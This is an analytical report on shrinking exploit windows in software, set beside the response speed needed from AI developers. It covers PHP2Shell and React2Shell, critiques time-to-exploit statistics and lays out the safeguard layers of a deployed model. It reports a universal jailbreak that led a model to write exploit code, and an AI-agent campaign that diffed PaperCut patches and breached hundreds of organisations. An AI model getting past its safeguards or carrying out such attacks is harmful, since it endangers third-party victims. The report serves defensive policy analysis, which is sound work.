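# Shrinking exploit windows and how fast AI developers must be able to respond

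## Exploit windows in software and in AI models

An exploit window is the period in which attackers can use a flaw in a computer system because no fix is in place yet. The idea comes from software security, where a flaw (or vulnerability) is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never meant to allow. An exploit is a working method for taking advantage of that flaw. Attackers used to need months to turn a newly published flaw into an attack, but now they often need days or hours, and AI can do part of the work.

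AI developers have a related problem. Users find ways past a model's safeguards, a copy of the model may leave the developer's control, and sometimes a model turns out to be capable of more harm than its developer measured before release. Someone then has to act, but it isn't obvious how quickly. Software engineers have worked on their own version of this question for about three decades, so their experience is a sensible place to start, although the comparison fails in a couple of important ways.

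### The life of a software flaw

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the repair of software flaws, splits the process into six phases. Someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks the report and ranks it against others waiting, then develops and tests a remedy. The public learns of the flaw, and the people who run the software install the remedy. In practice the phases overlap, and attackers can appear during any of them.

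A case from October 2026 involves two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that they are more than a decade old. As far as anyone can tell, nobody knew about them for most of that time.

The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, describes a two-stage discovery in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 a developer fixing something else noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory when it ran out of space. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit this but found no way to do it. Each possible fix also had drawbacks. One might break older programs, and another might force changes to dozens of add-ons that other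 people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. Then, on 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif privately reported a working attack with the same root cause, and OpenAI reported that root cause on the same day. The PHP Foundation describes the two reports as independent, but Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, which makes the coincidence less striking. Still, if both of them could find the flaw, an attacker probably could too.

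Coordinated disclosure followed, in which the finders and the vendor keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, and the vendor gives the fix early, under embargo, to the companies that serve the most users. The plan nearly worked, but on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' CVE numbers (their identifiers in a public catalogue of known flaws) began to circulate online. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the foundation also accused one software distributor, Chainguard, of shipping the fix before the agreed hour, which let attackers study it to locate the flaws while everyone else waited. PHP's maintainers released their patch on 21 October, a day ahead of plan and 71 days after Calif's report.

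Amazon had already detected an attempted attack on 17 October, as Poireault (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. That makes PHP2Shell a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before a fix exists. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, applies the term more broadly to any flaw without a public fix, whether or not it has been attacked. An n-day is a flaw that attackers use after its fix or disclosure is public, and PHP2Shell was also an n-day from 21 October onward. Time-to-exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first, so for PHP2Shell it was minus four days.

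That figure depends on what counts as an attack. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had broken into 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Counting attacks only from the first reported break-in would give a positive number, perhaps as much as a week.

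A flaw can also go from report to attack in days. React is a toolkit for building websites, and React2Shell is a flaw in it that likewise let strangers run code on a server. According to React (2025), its developers received the report on 29 November 2025, had confirmation on 30 November and a fix on 1 December, and published both the fix and the CVE number on 3 December. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* recorded the first attack attempts within hours of publication. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's national response team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several separate attackers used the flaw within a short period, causing several incidents at once. React's developers responded about as quickly as anyone could ask, but users who had not yet upgraded were still vulnerable.

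A patch does nothing until somebody installs it. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the PHP release, many operators were still working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell that it had arrived. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions so old that the project no longer issues patches for them. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Repairs are slow for other software too. For flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as already under attack, organisations took a median of 43 days to finish the repair in 2025, according to Tenable's *What are zero-day vulnerabilities?*. The first patch may also be incomplete. PHP's maintainers had to correct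 their PHP2Shell fix on 19 November, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. The exploit window for a piece of software therefore closes at different times on different machines, and on some it never closes.

### How a deployed model is built up

The system that users think of as "the model" has several layers, and a developer can change some of them much faster than others.

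The core of an AI model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Safety training adjusts these same numbers to make the model decline requests for dangerous help. The refusals are therefore part of the weights, and improving them means producing new weights, which takes further training and testing.

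Everything else sits outside the weights, on the servers. System instructions are text that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. A developer can rewrite them in minutes, but the model only tends to follow them and isn't forced to. Safeguard classifiers are a stronger barrier. These smaller models check the request, the answer or the main model's internal signals, and block whatever they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin annoys legitimate users, but an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only the harmless requests within the margin, not the dangerous ones.

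Account controls let the developer limit who may use a model and block people who abuse it. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, which can help it identify whom to block. These controls depend on what the developer knows about its users, which can be very little. When a US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of its models, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both.

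The outermost layer is hosting. Anthropic runs its models for its own customers and also offers them through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a change may have to reach several companies' systems before it reaches every user.

Two Anthropic products show how much the layers around a model matter. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

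All of this applies to hosted models, which people can use only through the servers of the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and run it privately. The developer may recommend system instructions and publish a classifier to go with the model, but the person running it decides whether to use them. Only the safety training comes with the model by default, and a user with some skill can remove it with further training.

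### Three incidents that call for a response

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak is much more worrying because it works across a whole class of forbidden requests.

The best-documented case so far is Fable 5's. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Within three days the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Commerce Department responded with the order on foreign nationals, and the model stayed offline until 1 July. The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an outside account by the Washington think tank CNAS, reported both the government's alarm and Anthropic's description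 of the problem as narrow, and left the question open. Anthropic later wrote that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the capability gain (what the jailbreak let an attacker do beyond the tools already available) was close to nothing. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but comparing the result with what other models can do seems the right test.

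In a weight leak, an intruder or an insider copies the weights of a hosted model. Somebody outside the company can then run the model without the developer's servers, classifiers or account controls, so they don't need a clever prompt to get around them.

The remaining case is a dangerous capability that is discovered after release, without anyone breaking in or bypassing anything. The developer tested the model and judged it safe enough to publish, but users or researchers then found that it could do something the tests had missed. PHP's history has a close parallel. The security team knew of the memory problem in 2024 but could see no way to exploit it. The problem was the same in August 2026, but by then other people had learned what it allowed.

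### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Much of the software timeline carries over to AI models. Outsiders find a problem and ideally report it privately, and while the developer checks it and prepares a fix, an attacker may find the same problem. Problems also spread between products in both fields. The React flaw affected Next.js and several other frameworks that relied on React's code, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures may also transfer between models, with several parties sharing the work of mitigation. React's team could list the affected frameworks by checking which ones used its packages, but someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to learn which ones it affects.

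The developer of a hosted model can deploy a fix much faster than the maintainers of software that users install themselves. React's maintainers could only urge people to upgrade, but when Anthropic replaces a classifier on its servers, the new one applies to every user's next request there. This removes most of the long tail of systems that haven't been updated. Some delay can remain on partners' platforms. In June, Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own products, but for its three cloud partners it promised only "as quickly as possible". A server-side change also gives attackers no patch to analyze, although they can still probe the new classifier by sending it requests. The developer can also search its own traffic for signs of misuse, whereas PHP's maintainers had to rely on companies such as Amazon to notice attacks on other people's machines.

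Jailbreaks are harder for developers to repair than software bugs. PHP2Shell came from identifiable errors in how the program handled memory and failures, so although the repair was painful, there was something definite to fix. A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples where to refuse and where to answer, so the boundary it learns is approximate and some requests will always fall on the wrong side. More training data can make the boundary more accurate, but not exact. Anthropic responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. This is less like a software patch than like the temporary protections that hosting companies put in place for the sites they ran while React's users were upgrading. React warned users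 not to depend on those protections, but for a jailbreak, a similar layer is often the only fix available, at least until the next round of training.

Software also has better-established systems than AI for reporting and rating flaws. React2Shell had a CVE number and a severity score of 10 out of 10 on the day it became public. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The CVE catalogue includes some machine-learning flaws, but *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that the disclosure system around it lacks precedents for many AI-specific cases. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of AI companies' disclosure policies, found that they consistently accepted reports of some kinds of model flaw and fairly often excluded others. A researcher who finds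 a jailbreak may not know whom to tell, and any resulting delay comes before the developer has started work.

The owner of a web server installs a patch to protect that server. But the person who jailbreaks a model is the attacker, and the victims are other people, who may never have used the model and may have nothing to install. Nearly all of the responsibility for closing the window therefore falls on the developer.

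Once a model's weights have leaked, the developer cannot close the exploit window. CERT/CC says one goal of any response to a flaw is to reduce the number of vulnerable copies as quickly as possible, which assumes that the people holding those copies want them fixed, and a thief does not. Developers face the same problem with a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, because they can publish a safer version but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it. The window stays open for as long as a copy exists. It stops mattering only when the model's capabilities no longer give an attacker an advantage, either because other tools have become as capable or because the likely targets have strengthened their defences.

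## What the time-to-exploit figures show

Security firms have for years published figures on the gap between disclosure and attack, and those for 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days. These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because the firms measure from and to different events and choose different flaws to time. Most of the series have fallen, and attackers probably have become faster. But some of these methods would produce a fall even if attackers had kept the same pace, so the size of the drop needs checking before anyone plans around it.

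### Four series and what they count

Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has the longest series of time-to-exploit figures. It averages the days from patch to first known attack across the exploited flaws disclosed in each period. SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 to early 2021. The mean then fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives minus 1 day for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. The samples are fairly small, with 246 flaws for 2021–22 and 138 for 2023.

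The starting point for measuring time-to-exploit may also have changed. SoS-VO describes the earlier rounds as counting from public disclosure, whereas Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* describes the 2023 round as counting from the patch. Disclosure and the patch often come on the same day, but when they don't, the two methods give different times for the same attack.

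Rapid7, another security firm, measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days in 2025. Over the same year, the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks rose from 71 to 146. However, CISA can list a flaw well after it is attacked, so the median would also fall if the agency's staff became quicker at adding flaws.

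VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited flaws, reports what share of them attackers exploited on or before the day the CVE was published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a share of 28.96% for the 884 flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in 2025, up from 23.6% a year earlier. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share fell to 23.43% of 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days to 80.

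VulnCheck's median is many times longer than Rapid7's because a flaw of any age can enter its sample. Only 47.7% of the 884 flaws had 2025 identifiers, and most of the rest had earlier ones (VulnCheck, 2026). The publication date is also a rough marker. Garrity warned that a flaw attacked on the day it is published is not always a zero-day (Infosecurity Magazine, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

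The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard built by Sergej Epp, the security chief of the firm Sysdig. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes medians of 771 days for 2018, 84 days for 2021, 6 days for 2023 and 4 hours for 2024. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026) quotes means, which fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. Both sets of figures can be accurate, because a few flaws attacked only after years raise the mean but barely change the median. Comparing the 2024 median with the 2026 mean would therefore make it look as if attackers had slowed down.

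| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included | Latest annual or half-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Disclosed in the period, with a known attack | Mean of −7 days (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Listing by CISA | Severe and newly disclosed | Median of 5.0 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | Any age, first known attack in the period | Median of 80 days (first half of 2026) |
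| Zero Day Clock | Disclosure | First observed exploit | Known exploit, grouped by year | Mean of just over a day (2026) |

The Zero Day Clock may not always measure the time to a real attack. According to Resilient Cyber, it draws on 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits from CISA's list, VulnCheck's list and XDB, which is VulnCheck's database of exploit code. Exploit code can be published without being used in an attack. VulnCheck found that much of the growth in exploit code for 2025 flaws came from AI-generated examples, some of which did not work. If the clock stops when such code appears, it will show a shorter time than attackers actually took.

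### How an average can be negative

An average like Mandiant's counts zero-days as negative numbers, so PHP2Shell would count as minus 4 days. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, one 60 days before its patch, one 5 days before, and the others 1, 4 and 10 days after. The mean is minus 10 days and the median is plus 1. A single zero-day exploited long before its patch can make the mean negative even when, as here, attackers exploited most of the flaws after the patch.

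Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit of minus 7 days as evidence that exploitation "is routinely occurring before a patch is even released". This was already true when the mean was plus 32 days, because most of the flaws in the sample were zero-days. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that zero-days made up 61% to 62% of the firm's earlier samples and 70% of the 2023 one. The mean stayed positive because some n-days were first exploited very long after their patches were released.

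The zero-day share also seems to have changed little since 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) reports that Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, below the record of 100. Greig (2026), in *Google*, puts Google's total for exploited flaws that year at 127. If the two counts cover the same flaws, zero-days were 71% of the total, almost the same share as in 2023. Rapid7's data on large-scale attacks also shows no steady rise. Rapid7's *2022 Vulnerability Intelligence Report* found that zero-days started 52% of widespread threats in 2021 and 43% in 2022, and Rapid7 (2024) attributed 53% of mass compromises to them in 2023.

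A rise in the share of zero-days therefore probably doesn't explain why Mandiant's mean fell from 5 days to minus 7. Attackers may instead have started exploiting zero-days longer before the patch, or n-days sooner after it. Investigators may also have become better at finding the first intrusion. If they discover that an attack began 40 days before the patch rather than 4, the mean falls even though attackers haven't changed their behavior. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its numbers may change as past incidents come to light.

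Mandiant's method may also have changed. prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks* reports that Mandiant left 15 outliers out of its 2023 average, and that including them would have raised it from 5 days to 47. If Mandiant did not trim the earlier averages in the same way, the 32 days for 2021–22 should be compared with 47, which means time-to-exploit went up.

The outliers also make it hard to tell how Mandiant counted zero-days. If the average covers all 138 flaws, the 15 outliers must have averaged about 390 days each to raise it that far. Yet CPO Magazine reports that only two n-days went more than six months before an attack. Those two were disclosed in 2023 and the report came out in October 2024, so their waits can't be long enough to produce that average, even if all the other outliers were n-days with waits of just under six months. Some of the outliers would have to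 be zero-days counted as long positive gaps, even though an attack before the patch should lower the mean. Perhaps the average covered fewer flaws, or perhaps the second-hand accounts omit a detail. Kutscher gives no method for the minus 7, so we can't tell whether the treatment of zero-days changed. The drop from 5 to minus 7 is small enough that such a change could account for it.

### Why recent flaws look faster than they are

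As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most flaws. They exploited barely 1% of those disclosed in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026). In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws was 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). All four time-to-exploit series leave out flaws that nobody attacked, so a median of five days measures how quickly attackers reached the flaws they chose to exploit. It doesn't measure how likely they are to exploit the next one.

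Leaving those flaws out creates a second problem, because a flaw published last month may not be attacked until next year, and until then it is missing from the data. If attackers always took 10 days after disclosure to exploit half of the flaws they use and 400 days to exploit the other half, the mean would be 205 days once all the attacks had happened. But an analyst who looked only 100 days after disclosure would see just the fast half and report a mean of 10 days. A chart showing 205 days for older flaws and 10 days for newer ones would make attackers appear to have become twenty times faster.

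VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how strong this effect can be in real data, because it breaks down each sample by the time between publication and attack. In 2025, 256 of the 884 flaws were attacked on or before publication or had no published CVE yet, which gives the familiar 29%. Discarding every flaw whose first attack came more than 31 days after publication, as a short follow-up would, leaves only 336 flaws and raises the share to 76%. The same cut raises the share for the first half of 2026 from 23% to 61%.

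The Zero Day Clock's figures for 2026 are in this range. Resilient Cyber quotes 67.2% of exploited flaws as zero-days, and Tom's Hardware later quoted 73.2%. The dashboard also charts how long flaws go without an attack. About 24% of the flaws from 2025 were still unused at six weeks, but none of those from 2026 were. The 2026 figure leaves out slower attacks because the chart includes only flaws with a known exploit and the year was still in progress. For example, a flaw from that spring that attackers would first use in December could not yet be on the chart.

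The clock's older figures may be distorted in the opposite direction. CISA released its list in 2021, so a flaw published in 2018 can't have been listed less than about two years later. Wherever the clock uses listing dates, its times for 2018 will be long however quickly attackers acted. Together, the two distortions lengthen the early times and shorten the recent ones. Epp's dashboard extends the resulting curve to a time-to-exploit of one minute, which Resilient Cyber reports as a projection for 2028, but the data don't support extrapolating that far.

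Rapid7's comparison is less exposed to this problem, at least if each year's flaws had about the same time to reach CISA's list. VulnCheck mostly avoids it by grouping flaws by when evidence of attack first appeared, so a ten-year-old flaw still counts. But its median depends on the mix of old and new flaws in each sample, and that mix changed. Flaws more than a year old fell from 36% of the 2025 sample to 30% of the early 2026 sample, while the share attacked by day 31 barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.6%. The median fell from 120 to 80 days because a smaller share of the attacked flaws were more than a year old and a larger share were between one month and one year old.

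Even that shift might partly reflect changes in how flaws were recorded and attacks detected. Garrity attributes a jump in exploited flaws from 2024 onwards to a few firms that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular tool for building websites. Systems for managing web content made up a third of the sample in early 2026, a larger share than in earlier years. VulnCheck also added new sources and set up its own decoy machines to detect attacks. All of this affects which flaws enter the sample, and so can change the median.

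### Giving every flaw the same amount of time

A better measure is the share of all published flaws, including those nobody attacked, that attackers use within a fixed number of days, counting only flaws at least that old. Suppose the earlier example has 10,000 published flaws, and attackers eventually use 100 of them, 50 within 30 days of publication. The 30-day share is 0.5%, whether the analyst measures it after 100 days or after ten years. If the analyst divided by exploited flaws alone, the share would be 100% after 100 days and 50% later, so it would again depend on the length of follow-up.

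Survival analysis uses more of the data. It comes from medical statistics, where researchers estimate how long patients live while many of them are still alive. For each day after disclosure, the analyst calculates what fraction of the flaws still under observation and not yet attacked had their first attack that day. Multiplying together the fractions that escaped attack each day gives a curve of the share still unattacked. An unattacked flaw published 100 days ago contributes to the first 100 days of the curve and then drops out, with no assumption about what happens to it next. In the example, the curve falls to 99.5% on day 10 and stops at day 100, where the observations end. The Zero Day Clock's chart looks similar but omits the unattacked flaws, so its curve must eventually reach zero.

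Garrity's analysis comes closest to the fixed-window measure. He grouped exploited flaws by the half-year in which their CVEs appeared and counted those with evidence of attack within 31 days, finding roughly 200 for the first half of 2026, against 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The number of published flaws grew by 45% in six months, so the share with early attacks fell. Estimating the total from VulnCheck's 1.4% ratio puts that share at a little under 0.6% for the first half of 2026. Evidence of attacks often surfaces late, as Garrity points out, so the latest count may still grow, but it would have to grow a lot to match the rise in published flaws.

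Rapid7's *New Report* (2026) shows the same pattern in more recent data. It counted 8,539 new severe flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year before, while the number of newly exploited flaws held roughly steady at 40. These figures are better evidence that defenders have too many flaws to sort through than that attackers are exploiting more of them, though Rapid7's headline is that the quarter "signals the end of traditional patch cycles".

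The evidence of a speed-up between earlier years and 2023 is firmer for n-days alone. Mandiant found that attackers exploited 12% of that year's 41 n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. Only two took more than six months, according to CPO Magazine, compared with at least a quarter in prior years. Short follow-up doesn't easily explain this drop, because even a flaw from the last day of 2023 was more than nine months old when Mandiant published its report. But 41 flaws is a small sample, and it excludes flaws that nobody had attacked by then. VulnCheck's larger sample showed hardly any change in timing between 2024 and 2025.

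### How fast defenders install patches

Whatever the trend, defenders are slower than the attackers who move early. Tenable gives a median of 43 days for repairing flaws on CISA's list in 2025, whereas attackers exploited over half of Mandiant's n-days from 2023 within a month. Resilient Cyber quotes another estimate, that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the listed flaws, and that nearly 10% were still open at the end of the year. The pace of repairs hardly increased until day 30. That estimate includes flaws nobody had fixed yet, so it doesn't have the selection problem found in the figures for attackers.

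Garrity describes a CISA directive that now recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw is already under attack, can be exploited automatically and would do serious damage on an exposed system. Meeting that target would mean cutting the usual 43 days by more than nine-tenths. It still wouldn't protect the first victims of a zero-day, who have no patch to install.

Time-to-exploit ends with the first known attack on anyone, so the difference between the two medians does not measure how long an organisation is under attack. The first attack may be a spy breaking into one ministry, months before criminals try the same flaw on everybody else, or it may be part of a mass campaign that starts within hours, as happened with React2Shell. An organisation that patches on day 43 has been vulnerable for 43 days but may never have been attacked.

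### What the data supports

Attackers use a substantial minority of exploited flaws before defenders can react. In VulnCheck's broad sample, this share has stayed between 23% and 29% since 2024, with no clear trend. In Mandiant's narrower sample of recently disclosed flaws, zero-days have been the majority for years. For n-days, the time from patch to first attack has probably also shortened since about 2018. The evidence does not show that the typical time fell from two years to a few hours, or that it will soon be a minute. It also does not show how much AI contributed, since most of the fall in Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit came before 2024.

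The 2026 data may look worse once it is complete. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, more than in all of 2025. So far, early attacks appear to be about as numerous as they were two years ago, even though many more flaws are now published.

Some practitioners still plan for attacks faster than the average. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and allowed another 30 for the patch to reach users. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls that timeline insufficient and treats a gap of zero between patch and attack as a "reasonable, though imperfect" model of what attackers do. That model would be far off for the average flaw, which is never attacked, but it makes more sense as an assumption when planning for a serious one.

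Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which flaws attackers will exploit soonest. Mandiant found that neither press coverage nor the release of exploit code predicted when attacks would begin. Among the 2023 flaws with public exploit code, 72% had no known attacks. Two flaws from that year had public exploit code and nearly the maximum severity score. Attackers used the one in a WordPress payment add-on a day after the code appeared, but took almost three months to use the one in Fortinet's network devices, which was much harder to exploit. Difficulty and value to the attacker seem to matter most, and defenders have to estimate both under time pressure. A team that sets its response time by the median time-to-exploit will therefore respond too late to the flaws that attackers exploit soonest.

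## How AI shortens the time from flaw to attack

Time-to-exploit figures can't isolate what AI contributes, because they combine several steps. An attacker has to find a flaw, or learn of one someone else found, then write an exploit, choose targets and run the attack. Faster discovery can lead to more zero-days, and faster exploit-writing shortens the time between a patch and the first attack. But time-to-exploit only measures the time until the first known attack, so it wouldn't change if AI let one criminal break into 400 organisations in the time it used to take to break into four.

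AI has probably sped up all of these jobs. The gains are easiest to see in finding flaws, where defenders seem to do most of the finding, and in carrying out attacks, where one person can now run hundreds of break-ins at once. It is much harder to estimate how many days AI has cut from the time before a first attack.

### Finding flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers vulnerability disclosures and attacks from January to August 2026 and compares the attacks with those in 2025. The researchers rated the risk of the flaws and identified those that AI had probably found. Greig reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

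Disclosures were already climbing before that. According to US government figures that Greig also cites, yearly submissions to the national flaw database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or roughly 29% a year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, which is close to the old trend, so growth sped up only after that. AI is the obvious explanation for a doubling in seven months, though probably not the only one. A handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, account for many of the new disclosures.

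Flaws found by AI also appear more likely than others to let an attacker run code on the target, but no more likely to get the top risk rating. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the probable AI finds would allow this, against 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers attribute the difference largely to people pointing AI agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything. The risk ratings support that explanation. Medium-risk flaws made up 58% of the AI finds and 28% of the rest, while low-risk flaws made up 39% and 69%, which leaves about 3% of each group rated above medium. The number of high-risk flaws did rise, from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Total disclosures slightly more than doubled over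 the same period, and high-risk flaws were still only about 3% of them in August. Google attributes the rise in high-risk flaws to a wider range of affected vendors and the timing of their releases.

The real difference between the groups could also be larger than the measured one. Google says that public data undercounts AI discoveries, so the comparison group must include some flaws that AI found.

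There is much less evidence of criminals using AI to find flaws that nobody else knows about. The first case came in May 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group planned to use it on a mass scale against a popular open-source system administration tool. The exploit would have let the group bypass the tool's second login check. Google told the vendor, which has since patched the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says only that this "may have prevented" the campaign, and the group's own mistakes had probably hampered it anyway.

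Google has high confidence that an AI model helped both to find this flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence SiliconANGLE lists all comes from the exploit's code, including its textbook formatting and a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that AI wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

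If criminals were finding many new flaws this way, the number of zero-days should have jumped. It rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026, and Mascellino reports that August alone had 22. Without August, the 2026 average is between 9 and 10, only slightly higher than in 2025. August may be the start of a larger increase, but one month is too little data to tell.

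### Learning of a flaw from its patch

Google counted 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month in 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 3 n-days a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026, so n-days more than doubled while zero-days rose by around a third. Google's researchers conclude that attackers are quickly turning published flaws into exploits, and that there is no "flood of new zero-days". That fairly describes where the rate changed most, but zero-days still account for roughly two-fifths of the increase.

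A patch helps attackers because it shows what the vendor changed, which usually points to the flaw. Comparing two versions of a program takes skill and patience, and language models can do a lot of it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using these models to compare versions, read announcements and adapt published exploit code. The wording Greig quotes is only "it is possible", which is much weaker than the study's general claim that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation.

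Attackers may also have exploited more n-days because there were more to choose from. By the summer, vendors were disclosing twice as many flaws as in January. In that case, AI would still have contributed, but by helping defenders find flaws that attackers then read about.

In one case, an agent built by the firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human direction. The US government warned about the flaw in February 2026. According to Greig, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups had joined within seven. These groups may or may not have used AI, but they didn't need it to move that fast, since attackers were already exploiting some n-days within a week in 2023. Mascellino reports that Google regards attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator and not yet an established trend.

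### From an empty workspace to 395 organisations

The best-documented AI-assisted campaign so far targeted PaperCut, a print-management program. Two firms studied it separately. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* draws on a network of sensors that record attackers' activity, and Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on the attacker's files, left in an open directory.

On 27 August 2026, PaperCut released emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*. On 31 August someone, probably a Russian speaker, began another campaign with an empty workspace and a set of AI agents. The agents compared patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, reproduced the flaw on a test system and built a tool for trying it on many systems at once. They broke into the first victim just under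 four hours after starting. About two hours later they had administrator control over a victim's whole network. Once the full campaign was running, they broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise eventually counted 440 compromised installations at 395 named organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the installations were in education.

This campaign does not change the time-to-exploit figures, because somebody had attacked PaperCut before the patch and the flaws' time-to-exploit was already negative. The four hours measure how long one attacker took to get from a public patch to a working attack. The attacker also waited four days before starting, so an organisation that patched within three days, as the US cybersecurity agency recommends for the most urgent flaws, would have escaped this campaign, though not necessarily the earlier attacks.

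Neither firm had a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the speed came from AI. A skilled person might have written the exploit in a similar time. Attackers exploited 12% of Mandiant's 2023 n-days within a day, before agents like these were available. What the attacker did after the exploit worked was more unusual. A file from 1 September shows the attacker feeding 517 systems into the automated process. Another from the same day sorts 291 failures by cause, so that the next attempt could deal with each cause separately. The tools could work on 200 systems at a time and retry the failures for up to 100 rounds. Criminals have always been able to do this troubleshooting, but it is tedious, and most victims wouldn't have been worth the time. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved, and that the techniques were familiar.

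People still played a part, though GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Some victims went untouched for days after the first break-in because the attacker hadn't yet reached them. The agents took passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 installations but gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. In at least one case, an ordinary Cloudflare web filter stopped them.

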